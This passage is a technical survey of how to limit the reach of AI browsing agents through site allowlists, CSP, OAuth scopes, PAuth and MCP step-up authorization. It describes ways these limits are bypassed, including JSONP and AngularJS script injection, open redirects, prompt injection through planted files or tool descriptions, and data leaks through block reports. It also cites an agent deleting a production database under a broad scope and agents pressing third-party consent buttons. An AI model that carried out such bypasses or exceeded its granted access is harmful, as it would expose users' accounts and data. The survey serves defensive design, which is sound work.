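Chrome uses a `redirects` parameter that applies to the whole list, and has adopted none of West's three replacements in the form he described. Mozilla's *[wpt-sync] Sync PR 58627* reproduces a note by Andrew Verge, a developer on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Verge writes that the browser follows all navigation redirects with `redirects=allow` and blocks them all with `redirects=block`, regardless of destination. Under the accompanying tests, a redirect from a listed host to the same host should fail by default, and the first address must be on the list even with `redirects=allow`.

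The code agrees with this account. Chromium (2025) defines two redirect settings, allow and block, with block as the default and nothing in between.

Other documentation describes a less strict rule. According to Chrome for Developers' *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026), Google's announcement of the public test, the browser checks the destination of a navigation redirect against the list. Report URI likewise says `block` refuses redirects to unlisted destinations. The developer's note and the tests are better evidence of what the browser does. Anyone who relied on the less strict description would list both the supplier and its login service, then find that the redirect between them fails.

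For the invoice, `redirects=block` stops the agent at step 2. `redirects=allow` lets it continue through step 4 even if the list omits `login.idp.example`, but it also lets every other listed host redirect anywhere. This is broader than West's marked entry, because it can't allow the supplier's redirects without also allowing the storage company's. Neither setting can limit redirects to listed hosts, which is probably the rule most people would expect from a list.

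Google tested the feature in Chrome 148 to 151 and then included it in the stable release of Chrome 152 on August 25 (Chrome for Developers, *Chrome 152*, 2026). West's draft is still a community group's proposal, outside W3C's formal standards process. When Google announced the test, *Intent to Experiment* (Chromestatus, 2026) recorded no signal of support or opposition from the makers of Firefox and Safari. According to Report URI's documentation for Chrome 152, other browsers ignore the header.

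In a review for W3C's architecture group, Toreini (2026) asked whether average developers wanted the proposal. He also pointed out a possible leak in the reporting system. When the browser blocks a request, it can send the blocked address to a reporting server. If that server is malicious, a script could put private data into an address that the browser will block, and the report would deliver the data to the server. A system that logs an agent's refused requests needs the same care about who can read the log.

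### Signing in without a redirect

Federated Credential Management (FedCM) gives sites another way to offer "Sign in with Google" and similar services. The site asks the browser to sign the user in, and the browser contacts the identity provider itself. This removes the redirects in steps 3 and 4, but the login host still has to be on the list.

Chrome for Developers' *FedCM* (2026) tells sites with an allowlist to add their identity provider's endpoints, or sign-in may not work as expected. Sites without an allowlist don't need to do anything. Google also recommends that identity providers document which endpoints sites should add.

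The sample header in the same guidance is less specific:

`Connection-Allowlist: ("https://idp.example/*" response-origin)`

The wildcard covers every path on the provider's host, so it will keep working if the provider moves an endpoint there, which is presumably why a site would choose it. It also permits requests to the account settings and anything else on that host.

The wildcard entry `https://idp.example/*` gives an agent much more power than it gives an ordinary web page. The same-origin policy prevents the supplier's script from reading the provider's settings page or clicking on it, so for a web page the wildcard mainly permits contact. An agent that may visit those addresses can read the settings page and press its buttons. It would therefore be a mistake to copy a site's allowlist into an agent's scope without narrowing it.

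### Subdomains and shared hosts

A wildcard such as `*.supplier.example` is based on the assumption that whoever controls the domain also controls everything beneath it. That is true of many domains, but `*.co.uk` covers thousands of unrelated British companies, and `*.github.io` covers the personal sites of GitHub's users. CSP compares only the ending of the name, so it can't distinguish these cases.

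Volunteers maintain the Public Suffix List, which contains endings under which unrelated people can obtain names, including `com`, `co.uk` and `github.io`. Browsers use it to stop one company under `co.uk` from setting cookies for all the others. A program can take the public suffix and the label before it to find the largest group of names that probably has a single owner. For `www.shop.co.uk` that is `shop.co.uk`, whereas taking the last two labels would give `co.uk`.

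An early CSP draft by Mozilla applied this idea to violation reports. Reports for a policy on `www.mysite.com` could go only to hosts ending in `mysite.com`. A tool that builds scopes for agents could similarly reject any wildcard placed directly on a public suffix.

URL patterns need the same precaution because they can also put a wildcard at the end of a host name. One entry in West's sample header is `https://*.example.:tld`, where `:tld` stands for any final label. A similar pattern for the supplier, `https://*.supplier.:tld`, would match both `www.supplier.example` and `www.supplier.test`, which a different company may own.

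A hosting company's domain appears on the list only if someone adds it, and until then a wildcard treats all the company's customers as one owner. The list also can't show that two separate domains belong to the same company, or detect when a company hands one of its subdomains to an outsider, as in the CNAME cloaking described earlier. West recommends secure connections, which require the server to hold a certificate for the name, to guard against attackers who tamper with the domain name system. But a supplier that deliberately points `metrics.supplier.example` at an advertising firm can let the firm obtain that certificate.

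Many customers of a storage service may share an entire host name, not just its ending. The host name doesn't show which of the user's accounts a request uses, and only the path separates one customer's files from another's. An entry with the path `/supplier-files/` therefore helps only if the browser compares the path.

After a redirect, CSP checks the host but not the path. Suppose the supplier changes its billing page so that files come from `www.supplier.example/files/latest`, which redirects to the supplier's folder on `storage.example`. If the page loads such a file itself, CSP checks only that `storage.example` is on the list, so a redirect to another customer's folder would also pass. Connection Allowlists in Chrome either block the redirect or follow it without checking where it leads. Neither mechanism lets a site accept the redirect only if it ends in the supplier's folder.

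### From a page's list to an agent's scope

Both mechanisms restrict a page using a list that the page's own server supplies, so a user who sends an agent to fetch an invoice has no say in what the list contains. An attacker's page will have no list, or one that includes the attacker's server. Google promotes Connection Allowlists for pages that run AI-generated code, where the site's owner wants to contain code it didn't write. But that code stays inside one page, while an agent moves between many.

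The restrictions change as the agent moves between pages. In WICG's explainer, a page's list applies only to requests that the page itself initiates. If the agent clicks a link on the billing page, that page's list should apply, but if the agent types a new address into the browser, it probably won't. The next page has its own list or none. West warns that even a script can sometimes escape its list by using another page of the same origin with looser rules. An agent with several tabs open could do the same unintentionally.

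Browser extensions have even more freedom. W3C advises browsers not to let a page's Content Security Policy interfere with extensions, because the user's wishes should generally come before the site's. This makes sense for password managers and ad blockers, but it also means that a site's policy might not constrain requests from an agent that runs as an extension. Google uses separate controls to limit the agent built into Chrome.

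The specifications show what engineers decided, but they contain no measurements of how often lists break or how many leaks they prevent. Researchers have measured the failures of CSP lists on real sites. The drafts show that people who know browsers well expected a strict list to break logins, shipped it with an all-or-nothing switch, and then had to tell sites to add their login providers.

Some of these compromises needn't apply to agents. CSP ignores paths after a redirect because a hostile site could otherwise use its own policy to find out where another site sends its users. A user or browser maker who writes the list is entitled to know this, so an agent's browser could check the full address at every step and allow a redirect to `storage.example/supplier-files/` but not to the folder next to it. The browser would have to hide the result of each check from the pages it visits, and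 perhaps from the agent too, since an attacker could plant text telling the agent to test a series of addresses and report which ones fail. The list would still need an entry for `login.idp.example` before the supplier's site redirected the browser there.

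## Site lists in use: measurements and fault reports

Sites have used CSP lists for more than ten years, and researchers have studied what the lists let through and how much work they take to maintain. Google ran the largest study of what they let through, and its engineers concluded that lists of hosts were the wrong tool for controlling scripts.

### How 26,011 policies held up

Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, searched about 106 billion addresses that Google's crawler had visited in the previous 20 days. They found Content Security Policies on about 1.7 million hosts, but a million of those hosts ran one of five e-commerce systems and shared a handful of policies. Removing duplicates left 26,011 policies.

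The researchers tested whether each policy could stop cross-site scripting, an attack in which someone gets their own code to run inside another site's page. For example, an attacker posts a product review that contains a script, and the shop's software fails to remove it. CSP is the second line of defence, because the browser should refuse to run a script that the policy doesn't allow. The researchers checked each policy automatically for four faults and called it ineffective if it had any.

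| Fault | All policies (26,011) | Enforced policies that limit scripts (22,425) | Strict policies (2,437) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows scripts written directly into the page | 84% | 88% | 0% |
| Sets no limit on plug-ins such as Flash | 12% | 9% | 14% |
| Allows scripts from any host | 22% | 21% | 0% |
| Lists a host that serves an unsafe file | 76% | 79% | 42% |
| **At least one fault** | **95%** | **95%** | **51%** |

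The well-known 95% figure is fairly weak evidence about site lists, because most of the policies it covers allowed scripts written directly into the page, so an attacker didn't need a listed host. The strict policies are a better test because they neither allowed such scripts nor opened the list to every host. Half of them still failed, mostly because of a host on the list. The researchers looked for only two kinds of unsafe file, so they treat their counts as a lower bound.

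Two kinds of script on listed hosts can let an attacker run code. The first is a script that the server generates on request. Some hosts have an address that returns a script beginning with whatever function name the visitor puts in the address (JSONP). An attacker puts code there instead of a name, and the browser runs it because it came from a listed host. The second is AngularJS, a programming library that searches the page for templates and carries out the commands in them. If any listed host has a copy, an attacker can load it and supply a template, even on a site that has never used AngularJS.

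Popular shared hosts are the most likely to have such files because they serve many different customers. Of the 15 hosts that sites listed most often, 14 had at least one, although two of those hosts were dangerous only if the policy also let pages run text as code. About one policy in six listed `ajax.googleapis.com`, which had both kinds of file. A site might need only one file from that host, but the entry allowed all of them.

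Listing the file's full path doesn't help, because CSP ignores paths after a redirect. If any listed host forwards visitors to an address the attacker chooses, the attacker can use it to load any file on the other listed hosts.

Longer lists were easier to bypass. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies of that length, while very short lists were still fairly safe. Cleaning up the ten hosts most useful to an attacker wouldn't have helped much. Those ten were enough to defeat 68% of policies, but the remaining hosts would still have defeated 66%.

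These percentages cover attacks that depend on a browser running a script inside a page, so they are not miss rates for agents. But the same underlying mistake applies to agents: someone trusts a host because of one thing it serves, when it also serves content from strangers. For example, an agent allowed to read all of `storage.example` can come across a stranger's file with instructions planted in it.

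### Trust that passes from script to script

Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed replacing the list of hosts with nonces, random values that mark a site's own scripts. Many scripts load others that lack the nonce, so they also proposed `'strict-dynamic'`, a keyword that extends a trusted script's permission to the scripts it loads. A script that appears in the page's text still needs a nonce, so the keyword doesn't help an attacker who can insert text into the page but can't yet run code.

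Google had tried both approaches on Google Maps Activities, an application with four million monthly users. The team started with a list in February 2015 and made five major changes to it that year as the application and its libraries changed. The list grew to 15 long paths and still included at least one address that an attacker could exploit. After switching to nonces and `'strict-dynamic'`, the team had not needed to change the policy again by the time of the paper. This evidence comes from only one application, run by the company that proposed the remedy.

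An agent's scope could similarly extend trust to redirect destinations, as in West's option of letting a marked entry redirect anywhere. Trust would extend through the server's redirects but not through links on the page, since anyone who can post there may have written them. This would preserve the distinction between the site's own choices and inserted text.

Open redirects would still be a gap, because the text of a link decides where a trusted server sends the browser. Inherited trust is also too broad for an agent if it includes everything the first host was allowed to do. A login host only needs permission to continue the sign-in and send the browser back. Limiting it to those steps would keep the agent off the settings page. It wouldn't help if the redirect led to an attacker's server with private data in the address, because the server would receive the data in the first request.

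A browser can enforce a nonce policy and a host list together, and the Google researchers suggest this for companies that want central control over where scripts come from. An agent could similarly follow a redirect only if it starts at an approved site and ends at an address on a shared list of login services. The second condition would exclude an attacker's server, but it would also exclude a supplier's own unusual login host, so the agent would have to ask someone before going there.

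Chromium's developers seem to rank inherited trust (`'strict-dynamic'`) above host lists but below approving each script individually. Chromium's *Web Mitigation Metrics* describes host lists as "mostly ineffective at mitigating attack" and sets nonces or fingerprints of individual scripts as the baseline for a reasonable policy. It also tracks a higher standard that excludes policies using `'strict-dynamic'`.

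### Ten years of maintenance

Few sites have adopted the remedy. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) found a CSP on 170,057 of the 819,002 popular sites that responded, more than double the number in 2022. About a quarter of the policies used a nonce, but only 1.6% used `'strict-dynamic'`, and 46.8% still contained the setting that allows scripts written into the page.

*Security*, in the 2025 Web Almanac, gives higher figures, with about 10% of policies using `'strict-dynamic'` and 92% allowing scripts written into the page. It counts only policies with a rule for scripts and uses a different sample of sites. Both surveys somewhat overstate how many policies allow scripts written into the page, because browsers ignore that permission when the policy has a nonce.

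Many current policies don't list script hosts. The most common policies in Web Almanac's data tell the browser to use secure connections or say which sites may display the page in a frame. Three-quarters of policies were 86 bytes or shorter, which leaves room for two or three host names at most. Where sites list hosts, Google's shared ones for tags, fonts and analytics are still the most common. Neither survey checked those hosts for unsafe files, so they don't update the 42% figure from 2016.

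Following individual sites over time gives a better idea of why lists are hard to maintain. In *Complex Security Policy?* (2020), Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to track the policies of 10,000 highly ranked sites from 2012 to 2018. CSP has a trial mode that reports what a policy would have blocked without blocking it. Of the 449 sites that tried out a content policy this way, only 130 went on to enforce one. The archive doesn't record why the others didn't, but a site would have had good reason not to enforce a policy if the reports showed that it would block parts of the site's own pages.

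Airbnb began testing a list of 17 sites in November 2014. The list had grown to 21 sites by March 2015, but a day later Airbnb allowed scripts from any host with a secure connection. It didn't enforce a limited list until January 2018, dropped it after three days, and tried again in March. The list that lasted had 33 sites.

The researchers also looked for the causes of 106 of the changes to Airbnb's listed sites. Changes on the start page explained 10. Following the links from that page explained another 15, but took more than 100,000 requests to the archive. Some of the other 81 may have had causes on pages they didn't fetch. Still, the result suggests that it would be hard to write an agent's list by looking at a site from outside, as a user would have to.

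A list can also become unsafe without being edited. Of 373 sites that listed allowed domains for scripts, 50 had at some point included one that an attacker might have exploited. Some of these domains had expired, so anyone could have registered them. Others were misspelled or pointed to addresses on private networks, where another user of the same network could have answered the request. The credit bureau Experian listed `optmster.com`, apparently a misspelling, for seven months.

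### What administrators have to add

Companies that restrict their employees' browsing face the same difficulty, because a permitted service may need other domains in order to work. Cisco's *Add Required Domains to Allow List for Block Page Bypass* lists the extra domains that well-known services need. It is written for administrators of Umbrella, a filtering service with a mode that permits only listed domains.

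Only five of the thirteen entries for Spotify's web player are on `spotify.com`. LinkedIn's entries include several hosts that belong to audience measurement companies. For Reddit and the job site Monster, Cisco marks some hosts as necessary specifically for logging in, which is step 3 of the invoice task on the company's own domain.

Spotify's entries also include `cloudfront.net`, the domain of Amazon's CDN, and OneDrive's include `akamai.net`, which belongs to another large CDN. If these entries cover subdomains, as their presence in the table suggests, then allowing Spotify or OneDrive also allows access to files from many unrelated companies. The table separately lists one host under `cloudfront.net`, which the broader entry would make unnecessary. Perhaps someone found it easier to allow the whole network than to keep the list of hosts up to date. The administrator can't limit the entry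 to a path, because this mode checks only DNS requests, which don't contain paths.

Cisco's table of domains includes Windows Live Messenger and Google Talk, which their makers shut down years ago. Cisco warns that the table applies to North America and that the necessary domains can vary by language and location. The table gives no domains for Dropbox and Box and refers administrators to those companies' own lists. This leaves the work to the companies that know which domains are needed, but an agent's user would need every supplier to publish such a list.

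Login providers' domains can be hard to list, even for a browser used only for signing in. Palo Alto Networks makes a program that connects employees to their company's network and has a small built-in browser for signing in. To improve security, Palo Alto Networks restricted that browser to a short list of trusted domains. The program fills in most of the list itself, adding its own servers and the identity provider's main domain. If the provider uses another domain, for example to ask for a second proof of identity such as a code, an administrator has to add it by hand in the Windows registry.

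This design takes much of the list from existing settings, which should reduce the number of blocked logins. The sites it misses may appear only for some users or on some days. For example, a test login with only a password could succeed, but the first employee who has to enter a code would then find that page blocked.

None of these documents gives a count of failures, but they show that makers of filtering software found login and CDN hosts missing from site lists often enough to write instructions for handling the problem.

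### A coding agent stopped at the login page

GitHub's Copilot coding agent works on software in the background and submits its changes for review. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now has its own web browser* (2025) announced that the agent could open the application it was changing, reproduce faults and check its work. The browser runs through Playwright, a Microsoft tool for controlling browsers from software. Playwright connects to the agent as an MCP server, a program that offers tools to a language model through a common protocol.

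In *Enabling Copilot Agent PlayWright MCP Server external access*, a thread on GitHub's community forum, graham83 described an application that used Microsoft's Azure B2C service for sign-in. The agent failed with the error `ERR_BLOCKED_BY_CLIENT` every time it was redirected to that service, so it couldn't get into the application it was supposed to test. One reply suggested overriding the browser's settings. A later one said there still seemed to be no solution, and another user thought the limit was meant to prevent data leaks.

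That user was probably right. According to GitHub's current documentation, the browser can by default open only pages hosted in the agent's own environment. This is an excellent limit for a page that needs no outside login, because there is almost nowhere for data to go, but the developer's application needed one more host.

GitHub also gives the agent a firewall with a list that users can edit. According to GitHub's instructions, the firewall covers only programs the agent starts through its command-line tool and doesn't apply to MCP servers, which include the browser. Adding the login host to the firewall's list therefore wouldn't have solved this problem. Someone who gives the browser wider access might also assume that the firewall still limits it, which is a more dangerous mistake.

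The firewall's default list allows access to sites where programmers download software, such as package registries. In July 2025, GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) announced settings for adding hosts, removing the default list or turning off the firewall. When the firewall blocks a request, the agent's submission includes a warning with the address and the command that tried to reach it. A developer can therefore add hosts one at a time as requests fail, although the warning doesn't show whether the request was a good idea.

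Entries in this list also differ in scope from entries in CSP. In GitHub's firewall, `supplier.example` covers all subdomains, so it would allow steps 1, 2 and 4 of the invoice task. In CSP, the same entry covers only the exact host. An administrator who copied a list unchanged from one system to the other would change which hosts it covers.

Playwright has its own list of allowed origins, but its documentation warns that the list is not a security boundary and "does not affect redirects". That seems to conflict with the forum report, in which the browser stopped at a redirect. The application may have used a script to send the browser to the login page. Playwright would treat that as a new request, whereas it would have let a server's redirect through. The forum post neither confirms this explanation nor rules it out. If the explanation is correct, the same list would block one site's login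 and allow another's, depending on how each site was programmed.

A forum thread can show that this fault happens in a real product, but not how often. People whose agents sign in without trouble have no reason to post, and agents also fail at logins for reasons unrelated to lists. In *Agent Browser*, a report about the coding tool Cursor, Google's sign-in window stayed blank and the agent's clicks landed in the wrong place. In *Codex Browser blocked on Personal Pro*, OpenAI's coding agent refused to open any page, even on the user's own machine, because it couldn't verify whether an administrator had set a policy. To isolate the failures that a site list causes, someone would have to run the same tasks on the same live sites, once with the list and once without it.

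## What OAuth's scopes teach

A site list fails at the login page because it limits which sites an agent may pass through. OAuth, the standard way for one program to get limited access to a user's account at another company, places the limit at the service that holds the account. That service checks each request against the permissions the user granted, and the user never gives the program a password.

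### From consent screen to token

Suppose that `supplier.example` has an API, an interface through which programs request data, and that the user's agent fetches the invoice there instead of through web pages. In OAuth's terms the agent's software is the client. The supplier also runs an authorization server, which handles permissions. Dimova, Van Goethem and Joosen (2023), in *Everybody’s Looking for SSOmething*, describe the usual sequence, which would go like this for the invoice:

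1. The agent's developer registers the client and its return address with the authorization server, which gives the client an identifier.
2. The client sends the user's browser to the authorization server. The link contains the identifier, the return address and a scope string, such as `invoices.read`.
3. The user signs in and sees a consent screen with the client's name and the permissions it wants.
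4. If the user agrees, the authorization server sends the browser to the return address with a code.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token.
6. The client sends the token with each request to the API, which checks it before answering.

The current security guidance, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700; Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), recommends tying each token to one service and to particular actions there. The service then has to verify that the token covers each request from the client.

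The redirects in steps 2 and 4 happen once, in the user's browser. After that, the agent only needs to contact the API, and the token grants the same access whatever route the browser took to get it. The supplier could change its login provider or CDN without anyone editing an allowlist. Where an API exists, OAuth largely avoids the redirect problem.

OAuth scopes don't help when an agent works through web pages in the user's signed-in browser, because no scope there separates opening an invoice from changing a billing setting. A small supplier may well have no API, in which case the agent would have to use the website.

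A scope also doesn't limit what the agent does with an invoice after reading it. An agent with permission to read invoices can still send one to an attacker's server unless something else restricts its network access.

### Return addresses became literal

The code in step 4 goes to the return address in the link. An attacker who can change that address may receive the code and exchange it for a token, so the authorization server compares the address with the one the developer registered.

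Some servers let developers register a pattern instead of a full address. Lodderstedt and colleagues give the example `https://*.somesite.example/*`, which a developer might use to cover all of a company's subdomains. A poorly written matching program can let the first asterisk stand for any characters and accept `https://attacker.example/.somesite.example`, which is on the attacker's server. Even with correct matching, an attacker who takes over a forgotten subdomain has an address that fits the pattern.

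Narrower patterns failed too. In another example, the pattern fixes the host and path but allows any parameters after the question mark. The page at that address is an open redirect, so the attacker puts their own address in the parameters and the page forwards the browser there with the access token attached.

After attackers exploited such flaws on real services, RFC 9700 required the two addresses to match exactly, character for character. Only the port number may differ, and only for programs installed on the user's computer. These programs receive the code at `localhost`, the machine's name for itself, and can't know in advance which port will be free. A server may also skip this check if it can verify who sent the request and that nobody altered it, for example through a signature.

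Literal scopes seem to work well here, but under unusually favourable conditions. The developer who registers the address also controls it, there are usually only a few to register, and a mistake shows up the first time someone tests the login. By contrast, a user listing hosts for the invoice task controls none of them.

The rule does suggest a better way to handle step 4 of the original browser task, where the login service sends the browser back to `www.supplier.example/callback`. The agent's browser could record which site started the login and let the login service redirect only to that site. This needs no list entry for the return trip, and it is safer than letting the login host redirect anywhere, because an attacker can register their own client with a genuine identity provider.

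### Permission names proved too coarse

An OAuth scope is a fixed name for a permission, which the service defines in advance. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023) say in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396) that such names are enough for reading a user's profile but not for transferring 45 euros to a particular merchant. They also mention that a scope called `read` is ambiguous when it might apply to both a user's email and their cloud storage.

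An earlier extension, RFC 8707 on resource indicators, deals with that ambiguity. The client adds a `resource` parameter with the address of the service where it intends to use the token, and other services should then refuse the token. This settles where a permission applies, but `read` still covers everything the user has at that service.

RFC 9396 lets the client describe the permission in a structured form. For the invoice, the nearest ordinary scope would be:

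`invoices.read`

A structured request might be:

```
[
  {
    "type": "supplier_invoice",
    "locations": ["https://api.supplier.example/invoices"],
    "actions": ["read"],
    "datatypes": ["pdf"]
  }
]
```

The request has no invoice number because the agent doesn't know it yet. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a client asks to read a medical record without knowing its number. The user picks the record on the consent screen, and the authorization server adds its identifier to the permission. The supplier could define `supplier_invoice` to work the same way, so that the token covers one invoice.

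| What the agent tries to do | With `invoices.read` | With the structured request, after the user picks an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Read the latest invoice | allowed | allowed |
| Read last year's invoices | allowed | refused |
| Switch to electronic delivery | refused | refused |
| Send the invoice to an outside server | not covered | not covered |

Even the ordinary scope protects the delivery setting, which the five-host list did not. The structured request also protects the older invoices, but the user will have to pick again next month.

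A request in this format can cover more than its writer intended, because each object covers every combination of the values in its fields. An object that lists the actions `read` and `write` and the data types `contacts` and `photos` covers all four combinations. A client that needs only to read contacts and write photos has to send two objects.

Structured requests also make more work for the supplier, which must define each type of request, decide how to explain it on the consent screen and make the API enforce it. There is no general way to tell whether one structured request is wider than another, since the meaning of each field depends on the API. The proofs that intent only restricts a scope depend on a program being able to check whether one scope lies inside another. For structured requests, someone has to write that check separately for each type.

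Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol*, recommend similarly narrow permissions for agents that deal with other agents. Their example is a token that allows one payment to one hotel and expires within five minutes. To avoid tiring users with requests, they would let one approval cover a series of related payments, such as a flight, a hotel and a taxi.

### How much sites ask for

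Another response to coarse permissions is incremental consent, in which a client starts with a small scope and asks for more when it needs it. Websites seem to do this rarely. Dimova and colleagues spent ten minutes on each of 100 sites with OAuth login, trying features that might need more data, and no site asked for a further scope after the user signed in.

For their main study, they crawled 100,000 popular sites from a university network in the EU in October 2021. A program looked for login buttons, clicked them and read the scopes from the resulting requests. It found OAuth logins on 6,211 sites, and 1,151 of these (18.5%) asked for at least one "non-minimal" scope, meaning one beyond the minimum the identity provider offers.

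A non-minimal request can still be necessary. A dating site, for example, may have a reason to ask for the user's age. To find out how often sites needed the extra data, the researchers took 100 random sites that asked for it and cut the request to the minimum. Login worked as before on 65. Another 24 asked the user for the missing information after login, but eight of those did so even when they had received the full scope. The other 11 showed an error or refused the login.

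If those 100 sites are typical, about 12% of sites with OAuth login were asking for something that login didn't need. The researchers looked only at the first page after login, so some sites may have used the data later. The figures are also five years old and cover websites rather than agents. But an agent's developer has the same incentive to ask for a wide scope once to avoid failures later.

The scopes a provider offers also affect how much access sites request. Twitter offered three: read, read and write, and read and write plus private messages. Three-quarters of sites with Twitter login asked for one of the two that allow writing. Google offered 269 scopes, and only 3% of sites with Google login asked for more than the minimum. But offering more scopes doesn't guarantee that sites will request less access. Microsoft offered 23, and 29 of the 35 sites that used its login asked for more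 than the minimum.

Users could rarely correct this on the consent screen. Of the 33 identity providers in the study, five let users grant only some of the permissions a site requested.

### Deriving the permission from the task

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that better menus of scopes won't solve the problem, because an OAuth scope covers an operator, such as "transfer", whereas a user authorizes an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". If the user approves the scope, the bank will accept a transfer of any amount to anyone.

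A scope such as "transfer up to $500" still allows a $499 transfer when the user said $100, and adding recipients and dates multiplies the number of scopes. Some values aren't known when the user consents, such as the amount of a payment for a quarter of a credit card balance that the card company hasn't reported yet. Structured requests can include an amount and a recipient, but Sharma and colleagues point out that those values must be fixed in advance, so a task with several steps becomes a series of approvals.

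The proposed alternative, PAuth, treats the user's request as the authorization. Each service works out which calls the request implies and accepts only those. In the main example, the user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the card balance is over $1,000.

1. The user signs the text of the task. The agent's software sends it to both banks, with a description of the tools that each bank offers.
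2. At each bank, a language model translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The bank never runs this program.
3. Ordinary software extracts the parts that determine the calls to that bank, which the researchers call a slice. Chase's slice permits a transfer to the Citi card of a quarter of the balance Citi reports, if that balance is over $1,000.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which also records the call that produced the number.
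5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, checks that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides by four and compares the result with the requested amount.

If the agent asks for $301, or for $300 to a different account, the call doesn't match. Chase then asks the user about that particular transfer.

Only step 2 uses a language model. The checks in step 5 are deterministic, so the same call with the same evidence always gets the same answer, and text on a web page can't change the bank's answer. PAuth therefore interprets the purpose of the request once and enforces the result literally.

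The user wouldn't have to pick an invoice number, because "latest" could be worked out from the list of invoices. The supplier would expect the agent to request that list and then download the newest invoice. If the agent tried to change the delivery setting because there was no PDF, the call wouldn't match what the supplier expected, and the supplier would ask the user.

#### What the tests measured

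The researchers built a benchmark of 100 tasks, mostly from AgentDojo, which Muruaga also used. They also wrote 634 calls that a misled agent might make, such as payments with a changed amount or recipient, calls to tools the task didn't need, and payments that skipped a condition.

| | Tasks completed without asking the user | Off-task calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
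| Wording with missing details filled in | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

The first row is closer to ordinary use. In the other 29 tasks, the request left something out or referred to a file or message for the details. In one, the user told the agent to update the rent payment but didn't give the new amount. Asking the user is reasonable, but it interrupts the task. PAuth encourages the agent to look up missing details beforehand, add them to the request and have the user confirm the new text.

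The perfect blocking score is mainly evidence that the matching works. The researchers created the off-task calls by changing values that the rules fix, and a correct comparison would reject nearly all of these. Translating requests into programs is harder. GPT-4.1 produced correct programs for all the fully specified tasks, by the researchers' own inspection, and three other models did so on parts of the benchmark. This is much better than Zhu and Wang's certificates, which often named the wrong resources, but PAuth used stronger models and requests whose missing details had been filled in.

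Two of the published rules show how much still depends on interpretation. In one task, the user has moved and wants the standing order for rent to go to a new landlord. The rule matches only an order that already pays the new landlord. If the order still pays the old one, as the request suggests, the rule won't match and the bank will ask the user.

The same task includes refunding $10 that the user "just got" from a friend. The rule searches the last ten transactions for an incoming payment of $10 and permits a refund to whoever sent it, without checking whether the sender is the friend. If someone else also sent the user $10, the bank could approve a refund to the wrong person, though the loss here would be small.

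Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors will usually block a legitimate call, because a wrong rule is unlikely to match an attacker's account number by chance. This is convincing for random errors, but less so when the bank's model and the agent misread a request in the same way, since the bank would then accept the agent's mistake.

#### What PAuth assumes

PAuth assumes that the user reviews every task carefully before signing it and that the interface shows the real text. It also assumes that each service reports its own data accurately and that its model translates unambiguous tasks correctly. The researchers consider ambiguous requests a separate problem, but they are a large part of the problem for an intent-based scope.

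They also say that nobody can inject a prompt into the translating model, because it has no access to outside data. That seems too strong. The model reads tool descriptions from every connected service, and a hostile service could put misleading text in its own descriptions.

Every service in the task also sees the full request, so the bank would learn whatever else the user asked for. Translation costs up to four cents per task, and each service has to pay for it separately. A service that doesn't want to change its systems could rely on an intermediary that holds the OAuth tokens and makes the checks, but the user would have to trust that intermediary.

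### Asking for more during a task

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which many agents use to access outside tools, takes a simpler approach. It builds on OAuth and lets an agent request a wider scope when a service rejects a call. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) calls this step-up authorization.

Suppose the invoice agent has a token for `invoices.read`, finds no PDF and tries to switch the account to electronic delivery. The supplier's server should refuse with a message like this:

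`WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope", scope="account.write"`

The agent's software adds `account.write` to the scopes it requested before and starts a new authorization for the whole set. If the user agrees, the software retries the call. Under the rules, software acting for a user should attempt this, with a limit on retries.

This is a fairly good answer to who may widen a scope. The service has the information about what the call needs, so it specifies the missing permission, and the user decides whether to grant it. With a redirect, the service has the same information, but the user doesn't get to decide.

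However, a consent screen for `account.write` doesn't show the user that the agent is trying to stop the paper invoices. The server's refusal can include an error description, but the authorization server doesn't have to show it to the user. The IETF draft extension *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026) would let a service reply with a structured permission that the client can request directly. The supplier could then ask for approval of one change to one setting.

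Scopes also accumulate. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that agents' tasks can run for a long time and need more privileges as new information comes in, so under the latest version, clients should keep the scopes they had already requested. The invoice agent therefore keeps `invoices.read` when it gains `account.write`. But the step-up procedure has no step for giving up `account.write` after the change. OAuth lets a client request a narrower token at renewal, but the client has to choose to do so, and the user's original grant stays in place.

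WorkOS, a company that sells login software, gives an example in which a user grants an agent `admin:write` when connecting a server, and three hours later the agent calls a tool that deletes the production database. The token is valid and the scope is sufficient, so the call goes through. MCP has no standard way for the server to require a person to confirm the call first.

The initial scope can be too wide as well. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a call needs, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only what basic use requires, but a carelessly written list can give the agent more access than it needs. Authorization is also optional in MCP, and software support may lag behind the rules. When the API software company WunderGraph tested the official example client for *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, it concluded that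 step-up was not yet a solved problem.

A permitted call can also return something that widens an agent's powers. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of an agent with permission to create a cloud server. The same call might return a server that can only read the task's data or one with an administrator's credentials, and OAuth allows the call either way. Zhu and Wang propose quarantining such results until a separate check establishes what the agent could do with them. An invoice API that returns a download link raises a smaller version of this problem if the link works for anyone who has it.

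### Signing in and granting access

Signing in proves who the user is, while consent gives a client access to something. The two steps often happen on the same host, one right after the other, so a host list can't be used to allow one and block the other. Permission to pass through `login.idp.example` to fetch an invoice doesn't include permission to press "Allow" when a page there offers a third party access to the user's mail, but agents in Hossen's experiments pressed that kind of button.

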